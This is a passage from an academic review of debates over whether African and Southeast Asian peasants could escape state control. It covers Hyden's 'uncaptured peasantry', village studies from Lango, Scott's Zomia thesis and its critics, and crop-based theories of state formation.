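The growth of the 1960s is also hard to explain with Hyden's argument. Between 1960–62 and 1966–68, coffee production grew by 12.5 per cent a year, cotton by 13 per cent and cashew nuts by 9 per cent. In Geita district, cotton output rose by 60 per cent between 1964 and 1967, after officials cleared the area of tsetse fly and researchers bred varieties that resisted pests and disease. The farmers behind this growth already had plenty of land and strong family ties. Their land and family ties may have allowed them to refuse bad terms later, but something else must have changed to make them want to refuse.

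Besides getting low prices, farmers now often found little to buy in the shops, so earning more shillings was of limited use. Crops sometimes rotted while farmers waited for the state to collect them. Mueller describes villages on poor land where families grew two seasons of maize before selling any, because they feared starving. In the official figures, these families would look the same as farmers who had confidently decided they did not need the market.

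Staudt offered another reason why some peasants might not respond to prices. She pointed out that Hyden wrote about "the peasant" as a man, although African women grew most of the food for home use and spent more time on farm work than men. She quoted an old Zambian farmer who described a husband giving his wife 20 kwacha whether the family sold a hundred bags of maize or three hundred. A higher price gives such a woman no reason to work harder. Staudt suggested that women were even less dependent on the state than men, but that men captured them by controlling the land.

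Mueller rejected Hyden's argument. She called the resilient peasant mode of production a myth, and argued that the Tanzanian state was holding people on small farms that many would have been glad to leave. One official forbade members of an ujamaa village to work at a nearby tea factory. She wrote that peasants chose paid work over ujamaa when they could. As a Leninist, Mueller thought small farms held back both workers and industry, so she may have been too ready to assume that peasants wanted to give them up. But her examples show that for some families the valuable exit option was a job. Hyden agreed that peasant farming was holding Tanzania back, and they disagreed mainly about whether the peasants or the government kept it going.

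### Withdrawal in Ghana and Guinea

In *Disengagement from the State in Africa*, Azarya and Chazan found people withdrawing from the state in both Ghana and Guinea, which had very different governments and histories. Independence had brought the leaders of both countries great popular support, but as their governments became less stable and less useful, people distanced themselves in four ways. They learned to manage with shortages, they emigrated, they smuggled and traded on the black market, and they turned back to their own villages and communities.

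Only the last of these closely resembles what Hyden described. An emigrant needs work abroad and a smuggler needs a buyer across the border, but neither has to own a field. Guinea's president, Sékou Touré, acknowledged 1.5 million migrants in 1972, a very large number for a small country. Many Ghanaians went to Nigeria, whose government expelled them in 1983, so their exit option lasted only as long as another state allowed it.

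Azarya and Chazan therefore support Hyden's view that African states had a weak hold on their people, but they weaken his explanation for it. Townspeople as well as farmers withdrew from the state as its performance declined. A peasant and a clerk in the capital had similar reasons to withdraw, though a peasant with land and helpful relatives could probably withdraw further and for longer.

### What force could achieve

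The forced moves are the most obvious objection to the word "uncaptured", since a government that can load millions of people onto lorries and burn their houses has power over them. Owning land did not help, because officials took people away from it. Mueller thought the moves hit hardest among weak and scattered populations in the poorest areas, the people who should have been most independent if Hyden was right. The coffee growers of Kilimanjaro, who were deeply involved in the market, could stay where they were. After Klerruu's death, the government also stopped trying to move the commercial farmers of Ismani. Kilimanjaro was already crowded enough to resemble a village, so its exemption may have had nothing to do with bargaining power. Still, being able to fall back on subsistence farming gave poor families very little protection.

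In Hyden's favour, moving people did not make them produce what the government wanted. Officials largely gave up on communal farming during the mass moves. Coulson thought the acreage laws proved that communal farming had failed, because the government would not have needed to compel families to farm individually if the communal fields had been productive. An official can see whether a family lives in the village and can measure its six acres, but he cannot easily tell whether it weeded them properly or how many bags of maize it sold to a trader at night. In 1977 the government created the post of village manager to supervise production, but few of the appointees turned up.

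But low output is weak evidence of defiance. A family that wanted to grow as much cotton as possible would also have produced less after officials built houses on its field. Raikes, whom Johnston quotes, thought that constant orders from officials who knew little about farming had worn people down until they felt that someone in office would always spoil whatever they tried to organise. A farmer who felt this way might work less without meaning to resist.

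The peasants' leverage was also weaker than Hyden's argument requires. The decline in export crops did hurt the government. The volume of exports fell by 36 per cent between 1973 and 1980, and in August 1974 Nyerere warned that there would not be enough foreign exchange to import food the following year. But imports continued, and after 1975 a good deal of the grain came as food aid. Foreign aid averaged about 10 per cent of national income from 1970 to 1984, and exports paid for less than half of imports from 1976 to 1985. Donors thus gave the government another source of income, which made it less dependent on the peasants. Traders on the parallel market also supplied food to the towns, so a farmer who refused to sell to the state did not necessarily leave city people hungry.

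When the government did feel the loss, it reacted first with acreage laws and identity cards. It did not substantially change its economic policies until 1985 and 1986, after which farm output improved. By then donors were pressing African governments for reform, so it is hard to say how much the peasants' withdrawal contributed to the policy change.

### How much one country can show

Tanzania's experience shows that a state with the power to resettle much of its population may be unable to control what people grow or where they sell it. The reasons are hard to establish because so much changed at once. In about ten years, the government reorganised the villages, took over crop buying and let real crop prices fall, while the country also went through drought, two jumps in the price of oil and a war with Uganda.

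Kenya is the natural comparison, since it has a similar climate and Britain had governed both countries. Its smallholders also had strong family obligations, yet they greatly expanded their coffee and tea production after independence. Johnston attributes this largely to steadier policies and to Kenyan farmers' greater freedom to earn money and spend it as they liked. Hyden attributed the survival of Kenya's markets largely to foreign minorities and multinational companies. He could also have supported his argument with Kenya's scarcity of land. In 1985 Kenya had 0.7 hectares of arable land per person and Tanzania had 2.3, so a Kenyan family would have found it harder to live without selling something. Kenya's success is therefore consistent with both explanations.

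A better test would compare families who faced the same government and the same prices but had different amounts of land, labour and help from relatives. If Hyden was right, the families with the most of these should have been the most willing to refuse a bad price or a badly paid job. National crop totals cannot show whether they were, and Mamdani was one of several critics who used household and village records instead.

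## Village studies: were African peasants self-sufficient?

Hyden's argument depended on peasants having both land and relatives who could help in a bad year. Evidence from villages suggests that land was often easy to get, but that a family also needed tools, cash and neighbours who had enough to spare.

### More land than the hoes could dig

Mamdani tested Hyden's premise with his own study of a village in Lango, in northern Uganda, a region that counted as pre-capitalist by Hyden's standards. Poor and lower-middle peasant families there held about as much land (4.26 acres on average) as average and upper-middle families (4.2 acres). But the poorer families could cultivate only 1.92 acres, or 45 per cent of their land, while the better-off families cultivated 3 acres, or 71 per cent.

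Mamdani's explanation was a shortage of hoes. The poorer households had an average of 2.59 workers and 1.74 hoes, and some hoes were so worn that they did at most half the work of a new one. If extra hoes had dug as much land as the existing ones, a hoe for every worker would have raised the cultivated area to about 2.9 acres, close to what the better-off families managed. This rough estimate supports Mamdani, but he gave no count of workers or hoes for the better-off families. Those families may also have been larger or healthier, or found it easier to get help. The figures are also averages for a single village.

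The figures confirm part of Hyden's argument, since even the poor had land to spare. But the spare land did not feed them, and it gave them little bargaining power when a richer neighbour offered work. A family with three workers and two hoes loses little of its harvest if one person works for someone else, so it has reason to accept even a low wage.

A hoe cost far less than a field but was often still hard to get, as Bates (1984) explained in *Some Conventional Orthodoxies in the Study of Agrarian Change*. African countries imported many of their hoes, cutlasses and ox ploughs, and governments kept their currencies overvalued, which made foreign exchange scarce. Officials decided who got it, and farmers in effect had to pay bribes to get imported goods. A family that hoped to ignore the government therefore depended on it to let hoes into the country.

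### How neighbours' help became wage labour

The economy of affection was supposed to make up for such shortages. Its main form in Mamdani's village was a work team called the Wang Tic. Before colonial rule, the team's members worked on each family's plot in turn, and the host gave them millet beer or food. The gift was worth less than the work, but this mattered little as long as every family could take a turn as host.

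The colonial authorities then made the teams clear large block farms away from the villages, where each family had to cultivate an acre of cotton and food. Meanwhile the population grew, inequality increased and some families became too poor to provide the beer. Membership was compulsory, so they still had to join the team, but they could no longer call it to their own fields. In a team of ten families, a family that can host works nine days for its neighbours and gets nine days' work in return, while a family that cannot host may work the same nine days for only the beer. The teams still looked like mutual help, but they now moved labour from poor households to richer ones and to the colonial state.

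The system broke down in the drought years of the late 1960s, when more and more families had too little millet to brew. A drought hits a whole village at once, so neighbours ran short when a family most needed their help.

Poor villagers responded by setting up a new team, the Awak. Membership was voluntary, every member had to work and was entitled to a turn, and nobody had to provide beer. But members whose turn had come, starting with the most desperate households, began taking the team to work for a commercial farmer and keeping the pay. This was rather like a loan, since the family got several people's wages at once and repaid them by working on its neighbours' fields. In a bad month, that may have been more useful than having its own field dug. Still, the village's main form of mutual aid had become what Mamdani called a disguised form of group wage labour.

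In *African Peasantries, Reciprocity and the Market*, Lemarchand (1989) criticised Hyden for treating the economy of affection as unchanging. He suggested that it could turn into an "economy of disaffection", and that the useful question was when affection would survive the pressure of self-interest. In Lango, its survival seems to have depended on how equal the families were and how badly they needed money.

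### What a family could put off buying

Mamdani thought the Awak failed because its members needed cash for taxes and for goods such as tools, soap and medicine. Households could delay some of these expenses but could not avoid them for long.

Suppose a family harvests twelve bags of maize and eats eight. It needs 60 shillings a year: 20 for tax, 15 for salt, soap and medicine, and 25 for clothes and a new hoe. In a normal year it sells three bags at 20 shillings each and stores the fourth. If the only buyer cuts his price to 12 shillings, three bags bring in 36, which covers everything except the clothes and the hoe. The family can patch its clothes and hope for a better price next year.

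But the buyer still gets three bags and pays 24 shillings less for them. Without the tax, the family could get by on selling a bag and a quarter, and he would lose more than half of his supply. The tax therefore removes most of the family's leverage, even though the family keeps all its land and has enough to eat.

If the family puts off buying a hoe for several years, it will end up like the poorer households of Lango, with land it cannot dig. A family with no spare maize cannot wait at all, because it has to send someone out to work to pay the tax.

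A family that grows cotton can switch the land to food. If enough families do this, the government loses cotton it needs for export. Bates argued that when official buyers paid less than the world price, peasants who switched to crops they could eat or sell elsewhere were responding as any business would. Their choice could be explained without assuming that they disliked markets.

### Traditions that governments helped to make

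Hyden treated subsistence farming and reliance on kin as parts of an older way of life that colonial rule had failed to break. Bates argued that such descriptions of rural Africa were backwards, and that much of what looked traditional had come from dealings with markets and, above all, with states.

Bates began with trade. Relying on the anthropologist Jack Goody, he described routes that linked East Africa to Arabia and India long before the Portuguese arrived. West African empires sent gold, ivory and slaves north and received salt, cloth and beads. People in the region used cowrie shells from the Maldives as money. This is better evidence about merchants and rulers than about ordinary farmers, because a gold caravan could pass a village that bought almost nothing. But Bates also cited research showing extensive trade in farm produce.

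His evidence from the colonial period is stronger. Ghana became the world's leading cocoa producer within a generation, on the initiative of its own farmers. In Rhodesia, African farmers bought wagons, maize mills, pumps and ploughs. Farmers determined to keep their distance from the market would hardly have done this.

Bates's material on land is more directly relevant to the exit option. In 1912 the British government appointed a committee on land law in West Africa, which recommended strengthening "pure native tenure" and discouraging individual ownership. Sir Brandford Griffith, an expert on local practice, objected that people there commonly sold land. That same year, a district officer in Kenya found that Kikuyu families held land without needing anyone's permission and that many had bought it. Yet a later governor of Kenya wanted every occupier to be a "tenant of the tribe".

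British officials partly believed that they were protecting African customs. They also needed chiefs to govern for them, and a chief who allocated land had power over everyone who farmed it. Chiefs' friends and relatives gained land, and their political enemies lost it. This power was greatest where land was scarce, so the chiefs of the crowded Kikuyu and Ibo areas were much more useful to the British than those of the Kamba and Masai, who had more land per person.

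That comparison partly supports Hyden, since plentiful land did make people harder to govern. But his argument also depended on peasants having secure rights to land. Some had those rights only as long as they stayed on good terms with a chief, and others effectively had landlords. In Uganda, the British gave chiefs freehold rights to the best land in return for their cooperation, and the chiefs collected labour dues from the peasants who lived on it.

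In colonial Zambia, the land that peasants could fall back on was also useful to the government. The copper mines employed 30,000 people by 1930. When the price of copper fell, the companies dismissed workers just as the government's revenue was shrinking, and the government did not want to feed or police unemployed miners. It made land a right of tribal membership and forbade its sale so that miners would have somewhere to go, and the villages then supported them. A field at home might help a miner refuse a bad wage when the mines were hiring, but it also let the companies dismiss him without leaving the government to feed him.

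Officials created some of the villages themselves. The British South Africa Company, founded by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, forced scattered homesteads in north-eastern Rhodesia into villages and imprisoned many who resisted. Williams (1991), in *Capitalists, Peasants and Land in Africa*, noted that governments with very different politics often used similar policies to control rural people. Socialist Tanzania's villages are hard to present as a return to African tradition, because Rhodes's company had already done much the same thing.

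### Whether peasants could withdraw, and why

Lemarchand pointed out that Hyden's critics were attacking two different claims: that peasants were able to evade the state, and that they did so because of their values and their ties to one another. Bates mainly attacked the second. He agreed that peasants were withdrawing from official markets, but thought they did so because prices there were low.

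Kasfir (1986), in *Are African peasants self-sufficient?*, a review of Hyden's two books, doubted that an uncaptured peasantry existed and pointed to the limits that class divisions in the countryside and the towns placed on people's choices. The Lango figures show how such a limit can work without a landlord or an official. A poor family may owe the state nothing in a given week and still have to work for a neighbour who owns more hoes. Mamdani concluded that Hyden had mistaken middle peasants, who had enough to work their own land, for the peasantry as a whole.

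Hyden replied to Kasfir in *The Anomaly of the African Peasantry* (1986). He argued that African peasants were unusual because they had no landlord, unlike peasants in much of Asia and Latin America. Mamdani, in *Peasants and Democracy in Africa*, objected that this reasoning by analogy treats landlords as the only form of control that matters. The objection seems right, since a family without a landlord faces one less threat but still has to get a hoe and pay taxes.

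Another of Hyden's comparisons holds up better. He observed that rural Tanzanians could fall back on subsistence if roads, schools or water systems failed, whereas people in an industrial society no longer could. Waters (1992) repeated this point in *A Cultural Analysis of the Economy of Affection and the Uncaptured Peasantry*, a partial defence of Hyden. Waters, who had written about refugees, water systems and grain mills in western Tanzania, reported that managers in the field had come to rely on personal relationships through trial and error, and that few of them had heard of Hyden. This is useful evidence because the managers were not trying to confirm a theory. But it shows only that personal ties mattered in getting things done, which managers would have found even if every family in the district had been desperate for cash.

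The comparison with industrial societies also concerns survival, which is a much smaller achievement than evading the state. Most rural households in Tanzania did try to grow their own staple food, which would have kept many of them fed if lorry deliveries had stopped but would not have kept officials or tax collectors away.

Cliffe (1987) continued the debate in *The Debate on African Peasantries*, and Bates's examples show why the plural is sensible. A Ghanaian cocoa farmer who could sell land, a Ugandan tenant who owed labour to a chief and a laid-off Zambian miner would each have answered the question in Kasfir's title differently. Williams called his contribution *Primitive Accumulation*, Marx's term for the process that separates small producers from their land, and asked in the subtitle whether this was the way to progress. By 1991 Williams had compared four African cases and found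 that they were not all moving from peasant farming to capitalist farming, and that some seemed to be moving the other way.

More recent work has questioned whether "peasant" is still the right word. *Can modernity accommodate african 'peasants'?* argues that many rural Africans, perhaps most, belong to "classes of labour", meaning people who depend in one way or another on selling their work. That fits the poorer half of the Lango village, though their fields still mattered. *Peasants and Rural Social Protest in Africa* (1990) cites an older definition by the sociologist Teodor Shanin, who thought peasants were distinctive because they were only partly involved in the market and only partly controlled by a state or ruling class. On this view, Hyden was wrong to call peasants uncaptured, but his critics would also be wrong to treat them as ordinary wage workers. A family that grows most of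 its food can hold out against a bad price longer than one that buys it all. Hyden's claim is defensible in this weaker form, as long as the family also has tools, stored supplies and a way to pay its taxes.

### Who could afford to refuse

Within a village, families that could work most of their land and still had grain left over had the most power to refuse. Poor families had the most reason to want better terms but were the least able to wait for them. They sold their labour early, sometimes to neighbours who could hold out for a better price. If a cotton boycott had raised prices, better-off families would probably have gained most because they had more land under crops.

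Young men who left for the mines or the towns had a fallback only if their relatives and chief would take them back. This gave them a reason to send money home and stay out of local quarrels, even if they had left to get away from their relatives and chief.

Household averages hide further inequality within households. When a family had three workers and two hoes, one worker went without, and Mamdani's figures do not show whether it was usually a wife, a husband or a grown son. They also do not show who kept the money when a member of the Awak sold a turn.

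This matters for the exit option because a household can have a good fallback while some of its members have almost none. Suppose a family has a full granary. The husband can refuse to sell their cotton because his wife's maize will feed them both. But she may have no such fallback if she quarrels with him over the money or the work. If her right to the field came through him, leaving him would mean giving up the field and the granary and looking for relatives who would give her land.

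## Southeast Asia: flight from rulers and crops that were hard to tax

In much of Southeast Asia before colonial rule, land was plentiful and people were scarce, so a family that left home could fairly easily find somewhere to go and, if needed, someone to take it in. Lords needed followers to farm, build and fight for them, so they recruited people who had run away from other lords.

### Flight and changes of patron

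Adas (1981), in *From Avoidance to Confrontation*, complained that historians of protest had concentrated on violent clashes and neglected avoidance protest, his term for resisting a ruler by flight, concealment or a change of patron. He believed that people in many societies, perhaps most pre-industrial ones, preferred it to open defiance.

Many of his examples came from Java and Burma, where kings claimed enormous power but had trouble using it. Travel was slow, and kings relied on local lords and officials with followings of their own. Strong Chinese dynasties tried to keep officials from building such followings by banning them from serving in their home districts, but Javanese and Burmese kings had no such rule. A peasant unhappy with one lord could therefore look for another.

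In Siam, now Thailand, the law required male commoners to register under a master. Some belonged to the king and owed him several months of labour a year, while others belonged to a prince or noble, who often demanded less. A king's man who found the work too heavy could slip away to the estate of a noble, who had good reason to hide him. He could also sell himself into debt slavery, which was sometimes easier than serving the king, or disappear into the forest. Kings tried to stop these losses by having officials tattoo men's wrists to show whom they belonged to.

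Families could hurt a lord more by moving to a rival lord than by fleeing to the forest. Suppose two rival lords have 500 families each. If 50 families leave one lord for the forest, he has 50 fewer than his rival, but if they join the rival, he has 100 fewer. Families who switch lords still have a master, but probably a more lenient one, at least while the two lords remain rivals. If the lords agree to return each other's runaways, the families lose this leverage and can only flee to the forest.

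Peasants had other ways to escape their rulers' demands. Some in Burma moved to land that belonged to Buddhist monasteries, although historians disagree about how much this mattered after the thirteenth century. In Java, peasants could move to villages that rulers had exempted from tax. Others joined sects or became bandits. Javanese peasants with a complaint could also sit in the square in front of the ruler's palace and wait for him to hear it.

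### From avoidance to confrontation

Adas argued that colonial governments gradually closed these routes. They turned rival lords into subordinates of a single administration, so a lord gained much less by hiding someone else's peasants. They also registered people, surveyed land and built up police forces, while growing populations filled the empty land. As avoidance became harder, peasants turned more often to open protest and rebellion.

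The change was slow. In the 1830s the Dutch forced villages in Demak and Grobogan, near Java's north coast, to grow tobacco. In the late 1840s, large numbers of villagers fled. They could deprive the Dutch of their labour, but no Javanese ruler was still strong enough to compete for it. Famine struck the area at about the same time, so many were probably looking for food as well as escaping the tobacco fields.

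The shift Adas described fits Hirschman's idea that people use voice more when exit is difficult. But colonial governments also gave peasants more to protest about, including new taxes and compulsory crops, so rebellions might have become more common even if flight had remained easy.

### Why rulers wanted rice growers nearby

Scott also started from the shortage of people, but he was more interested in those who left the kingdoms altogether. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, he argued that the ideal territory for a ruler who lived off other people's food, labour and military service would have as many people and as much grain as possible close to the palace.

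Distance limited how much grain a king could collect overland, because the drivers and animals had to eat on the way. Suppose an ox cart carries 1,000 kilograms of rice and travels 15 kilometres a day, while the driver and animals eat 20 kilograms of the rice a day. From a village 75 kilometres away, the round trip takes ten days and uses up 200 kilograms. From 300 kilometres away, it takes forty days and uses up 800, leaving 200 for the king. Scott accepted that transport by river and along the coast greatly reduced this problem.

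Irrigated rice suited rulers because it fed many people on a small area and kept them there, since they were reluctant to abandon their ditches and banked fields. Scott wrote that a ruler needed people who would not run away and whose work and harvests officials could see and take. Rice fields were easy to find and the whole crop ripened at about the same time, so tax collectors knew where and when to come.

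Shifting cultivation was much less convenient for the state. A family clears and burns a patch of forest, plants it for a few seasons and moves to another patch while the trees grow back. A review of the book in New Mandala (2010) found Scott convincing on how long states had been hostile to this kind of farming. His examples ranged from Tang China, over a thousand years ago, to nineteenth-century Vietnam.

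### Fields and crops that were hard to tax

Scott argued that many hill peoples farmed this way because it kept the state away. If thirty families live in one valley and store their rice in granaries, a few soldiers can collect the tax in a day. If the same families have small fields scattered over several ridges and will plant somewhere else in two years, the soldiers might spend a week finding half the fields. Root crops such as cassava are even harder to tax. Cassava can stay in the ground for many months, so a family can dig it up as needed, while soldiers have to find the field and dig up the crop themselves.

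Scott applied the same reasoning to much of hill society. He thought that loose kinship groups, flexible ethnic identities and devotion to prophets helped people avoid being absorbed by states and kept states from forming among them. More controversially, he suggested that some groups had found it useful to do without writing. In his view, foraging and shifting cultivation were often adopted by people who had known states, rather than inherited from an earlier age. He called this process "self-barbarianization".

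Scott also found refuges outside the hills. *Stilled to silence at 500 metres* lists swamps, mangrove coasts, deserts and river deltas as places where states struggled to establish their authority. In the book he added the sea nomads of island Southeast Asia, who could attack ships and then disappear among the islands.

Scott's evidence for flight includes hill legends, Chinese military campaigns against hill peoples, and slave raids by the Burmese and Thai kingdoms. Uprisings in south-western China in the mid-nineteenth century also left millions of people looking for refuge. He admitted that the record before 1500 was somewhat speculative. His extreme modern example is the "hiding villages" of Karen people escaping the Burmese army. Their motive is clear, but it is weak evidence of why people moved uphill in 1600.

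Crops that are hard to take can also be hard to sell. Fresh cassava is heavy and soon rots, so a family that depends on it has a good fallback but little to exchange for salt, iron or cloth.

### How many hill people had fled from the valleys

The historian Victor Lieberman accepted that hill and valley societies had shaped each other, but doubted that many hill people had fled Southeast Asian kingdoms. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, Lieberman (2010) found no Burmese-language sources in Scott's notes. Scott had cited only four items from a translated collection of more than 10,000 Burmese royal orders. Some of Scott's reports of people fleeing did not mention hills, and others described people moving from one hill area to another. *Zomia reconsidered*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes Lieberman as calling this, except perhaps in central Vietnam, "a rather limited record of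 displacement and flight".

Lieberman also pointed out that several of the main hill peoples of Thailand, Laos and Vietnam had come from China, many of them quite late. He cited the anthropologist Jean Michaud's view that large numbers moved south only between the 1860s and the 1890s. This damages Scott's argument less than it may seem, because Scott said that most hill peoples had been avoiding the Chinese state. But it matters for bargaining, because the king of Siam lost no taxpayers when a Hmong family left southern China in 1870.

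People had lived in the Southeast Asian hills for a very long time before refugees arrived. Scott compared the hills to the swamps of Florida and of the Virginia–North Carolina border, where runaways took shelter, but Lieberman replied that almost nobody had lived in those swamps before the runaways came. Lieberman thought Scott paid too little attention to developments within the hills, such as changes in their ecology and culture, that had little to do with valley kingdoms.

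His best test of this point is Borneo, where peoples in the interior practised shifting cultivation, lived in scattered groups and spoke many languages, much like the hill peoples Scott described, but had no predatory lowland state around them. If they developed these habits without a state to escape, people in Burma could have done so too. Poor soil on steep, forested slopes gives farmers good reason to move their fields every few years, whether or not a state is trying to tax them. The comparison does not rule out flight in Burma, but scattered fields alone are poor evidence of it.

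Mandy Sadan, a historian of the Kachin people of northern Burma, agreed in a review of the book that people had fled from the lowlands, but denied that flight had created hill society as a whole (Sadan 2010). She thought many peoples in what is now Yunnan, in south-western China, had cared very little about the state for much of their history. She had studied the everyday and ritual language of the Jinghpaw, the largest Kachin group, and found no sign that they had once written their language and then given up writing. Some of their chiefs could read and write Assamese or Burmese, and used this in dealings with neighbouring states.

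### Trade, tribute and titles

Hill people often had good reasons to deal with the valleys. Michaud (2010), in *Editorial*, described caravan trails across the highlands that carried hardwood, animals, cotton, medicinal plants, silver and gemstones. Hill and lowland societies also exchanged tribute. This trade gave highlanders some leverage, because lowlanders wanted goods they could not easily produce themselves. But highlanders could not withdraw completely without giving up what they bought in return.

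Michaud's account of maize complicates the idea of an escape crop, because maize made it easier for both hill people and the state's subjects to live in the mountains. Maize reached Asia from the Americas in the sixteenth century and did well on the dry slopes of south-western China. It was easy to store, and highlanders fed it to pigs and distilled it into alcohol, which they traded. But it also allowed Chinese farmers from the crowded lowlands to settle in hills that had previously been too poor for them.

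Some hill leaders even sought ties to valley kings. In a comment on Hickman (2013), in *To Zomia or not to Zomia*, the anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson wrote that among the Mien and other upland peoples, only a lowland king could grant certain chiefly titles. Before about 1930, would-be chiefs competed for this connection. Jonsson, whose earlier work Scott had drawn on, said he had once thought of highlanders as people without states but changed his mind after getting to know Mien refugees from the war in Laos.

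Hickman, who worked with the Hmong, another highland people, particularly objected to Scott's treatment of religious prophets. Many Hmong prophets said they would found a new state. Scott acknowledged this but still treated their movements as a way of avoiding existing states, which Hickman said ignored what the participants thought they were doing. The disagreement partly depends on what the participants were trying to avoid, because a group can reject the Chinese emperor's officials and still want a king of its own.

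Leaving a kingdom did not necessarily make people free. Hill groups raided each other for slaves. They sold some captives to the lowlands but, according to Lieberman, kept a great many themselves. A young man with relatives in a strong village might have gained a great deal by moving uphill, but a stranger with no protector could have been enslaved there.

Leadbetter and Sastrawan (2023), in *Do mountains kill states?*, questioned the broader idea that states cannot develop in highlands. Airborne laser surveys have revealed the remains of Mahendraparvata, a city with canals, dams and a large reservoir in Cambodia's Kulen mountains. People were building it in the eighth century, before the centre of Angkor took shape on the plain below. The findings show that high ground alone does not prevent a state from developing. They do not contradict Scott's account of the region his book covers, because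 Leadbetter and Sastrawan deliberately chose places outside it.

Scott anticipated some of these objections. He wrote in his preface that his claims were bold and probably right in general, even if he had made mistakes in detail. He also said that hill people could evade states while copying their forms, which would explain some of the chiefs with royal titles. He later called Sadan's review fair criticism. None of this provides the missing evidence of flight. The safest version of his argument is that the hills were available to people who wanted to leave, that some did, and that hill farming made them hard to govern, whatever their reasons for adopting it.

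### Whether those who stayed got better terms

If this version is right, the hills could also have helped people who never moved there. A king who raises taxes does not know exactly which families will leave, so he may have to keep taxes low for everyone. Suppose that his irrigated land has room for 1,000 families:

| Tax per family, in baskets of rice | Families who stay | Baskets collected |
|---|---|---|
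| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 800 | 24,000 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 |

The ruler does best with a tax of 30 baskets. Some of the 800 families who stay would have paid 40 if they had to. They save 10 baskets a year because other families are more willing to leave.

This benefit shrinks if the king can replace the people he loses. Burmese and Thai rulers raided for slaves and resettled captives. Suppose that raids and guards cost the king 10 baskets a year for each family he captures, and that he fills every empty place. With a tax of 30 baskets, he would need 200 captured families and would keep 28,000 baskets. With a tax of 40, he would need 500 but would keep 35,000. He would therefore raise the tax to 40, and the remaining villagers would lose their protection because he could replace those who fled with captives from other villages.

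Departures can also make life worse for those who stay. If a village of 50 families owes 500 days of labour, each family works ten days. If ten families leave and the total stays the same, each remaining family has to work twelve and a half days. This may persuade more of them to leave, but until the ruler reduces the total, those who stay have to make up the labour he would otherwise lose.

Siam provides some evidence of better terms. Its kings reduced the labour that their own men owed from six months a year to four in the late eighteenth century, and to three in the early nineteenth. The kingdom was short of people after a Burmese army destroyed its old capital in 1767, and the king was competing with his own nobles for workers. The reductions fit the bargaining argument, but the kings were also earning more from trade and could hire Chinese immigrants, so they may have needed less forced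 labour. The competition also came mainly from other masters, which supports Adas's argument more than Scott's.

Lieberman gave further reasons to doubt that rulers depended so heavily on farmers. He thought Scott had exaggerated the importance of manpower and neglected sea trade, which supported thinly populated states such as Melaka and Aceh. A ruler funded by customs duties loses little when a rice farmer leaves, just as foreign aid made Tanzania's government less dependent on its peasants. Burmese kings also collected large amounts of rice from 700 kilometres away, although Scott had proposed 300 kilometres as the usual limit. In Upper Burma, peasants of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries were under intense pressure to give up their land, so some who fled may have had no land left.

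Over the longer term, the kingdoms of mainland Southeast Asia became stronger. Lieberman found that the periods of collapse between them grew shorter and less disruptive as institutions improved. People's ability to flee may have slowed this process or made rulers more lenient, but it did not prevent the kingdoms from becoming stronger.

The best test would compare taxes and labour dues in villages that were similar except for their distance from the hills or from a rival lord. Klein and Ogilvie made this kind of comparison for Bohemia and found that living near a town did not reduce forced labour. Without similar figures for Southeast Asia, the evidence that people could leave is much stronger than the evidence that those who stayed got a better deal.

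### Testing whether grain made states possible

Economists have tested a different part of Scott's argument, that states depend on crops they can tax. *The Origin of the State* (2022), by Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, argued that the type of crop mattered more to the rise of states than the size of the harvest. This challenged the usual theory that productive farming created a surplus, which then supported rulers, soldiers and officials.

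Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning in an earlier version. Farmers have to store cereals such as wheat and rice for most of the year, and the stored grain is dry, nutritious and easy to transport, so a tax collector can take it. Root crops are of little use to him even after the harvest, because they soon rot and are about 70 per cent water, which makes them expensive to transport. A community could therefore grow more cassava than it needed, and a distant king still couldn't use the surplus.

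In this theory, a ruler can create a surplus by taxing farmers who had none. Suppose that 100 farmers grow 10,000 baskets of wheat and need all of it to survive. A ruler starts to take some of it, and hunger gradually reduces their number to 80. With more land each, the survivors grow 110 baskets per person. They eat 100 each, and the ruler takes the remaining 10, for a total surplus of 800 baskets.

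Mayshar and colleagues also built a model in which farmers choose between cereals, which rulers can tax and bandits can steal, and tubers, which are safe from both. If a field would produce food worth 140 when planted with wheat or 100 with cassava, a ruler can take up to 40 before the farmer switches to cassava. If the wheat would be worth only 105, the ruler can take no more than 5, which might not pay for his tax collectors and soldiers. Cassava gives the farmer a fallback that doesn't require moving to the hills. In the model, a state can survive only where cereals are much more productive than tubers. Farmers there are no worse off with a ruler than with bandits, because the ruler protects them and keeps to a fixed tax.

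The main test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,267 societies, mostly from before industrialisation. It records how many levels of authority each society had above the local community, on a scale from 1 to 5. Simply comparing societies that grew cereals with those that didn't could be misleading, because a ruler might have forced people to grow grain. The test therefore predicts which societies would grow cereals from how many more calories their land could produce from cereals than from roots and tubers, based on estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

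This also helped them separate the effect of crop type from that of land quality. Suppose the best cereal in each of two districts produces 10 million calories a hectare, while the best tuber produces 4 million in the first district and 9 million in the second. The land is equally productive in both, but farmers in the second district would lose much less by planting the tuber, which is hard to tax. If the first district is more likely to have a state, land quality cannot be the reason.

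The main estimates, as Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in *The Origin of the State*, a replication with the same title, recalculated them, are as follows:

| How the effect of cereals was estimated | Additional levels of authority |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of societies | 0.71 |
| Using the crop advantage of the land | 1.17 |
| Also allowing for differences between continents | 0.89 |
| Also allowing for land productivity | 1.06 |
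| Allowing for reliance on farming instead of land productivity | 0.83 |

One level is roughly the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom, or between a large chiefdom and a state. Land productivity had almost no effect once cereals were taken into account.

Mayshar and colleagues found the same pattern in three other kinds of data. One covers the territory of 159 modern countries at fifty-year intervals, and they used it to study the effects of crops crossing the Atlantic after 1492. Farmers in the Old World could now grow potatoes, maize and cassava, and those in the New World could grow wheat and rice. Levels of authority rose where cereals gained an advantage over tubers, but not where land only became more productive. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single date, because permanent features of a country, such as its mountains, cannot explain a change over time.

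In the archaeological data, ancient cities, temples and palaces were more common where wild relatives of cereals grew and wild relatives of root crops did not. Among radiocarbon-dated sites, signs of complex societies increased after farming began, but only in areas where farming probably started with cereals.

### What the replication changed

Cook and colleagues reproduced the results almost exactly with the original data and code, but found that some results depended on debatable choices. They concentrated on the Ethnographic Atlas and did not retest the other three kinds of data.

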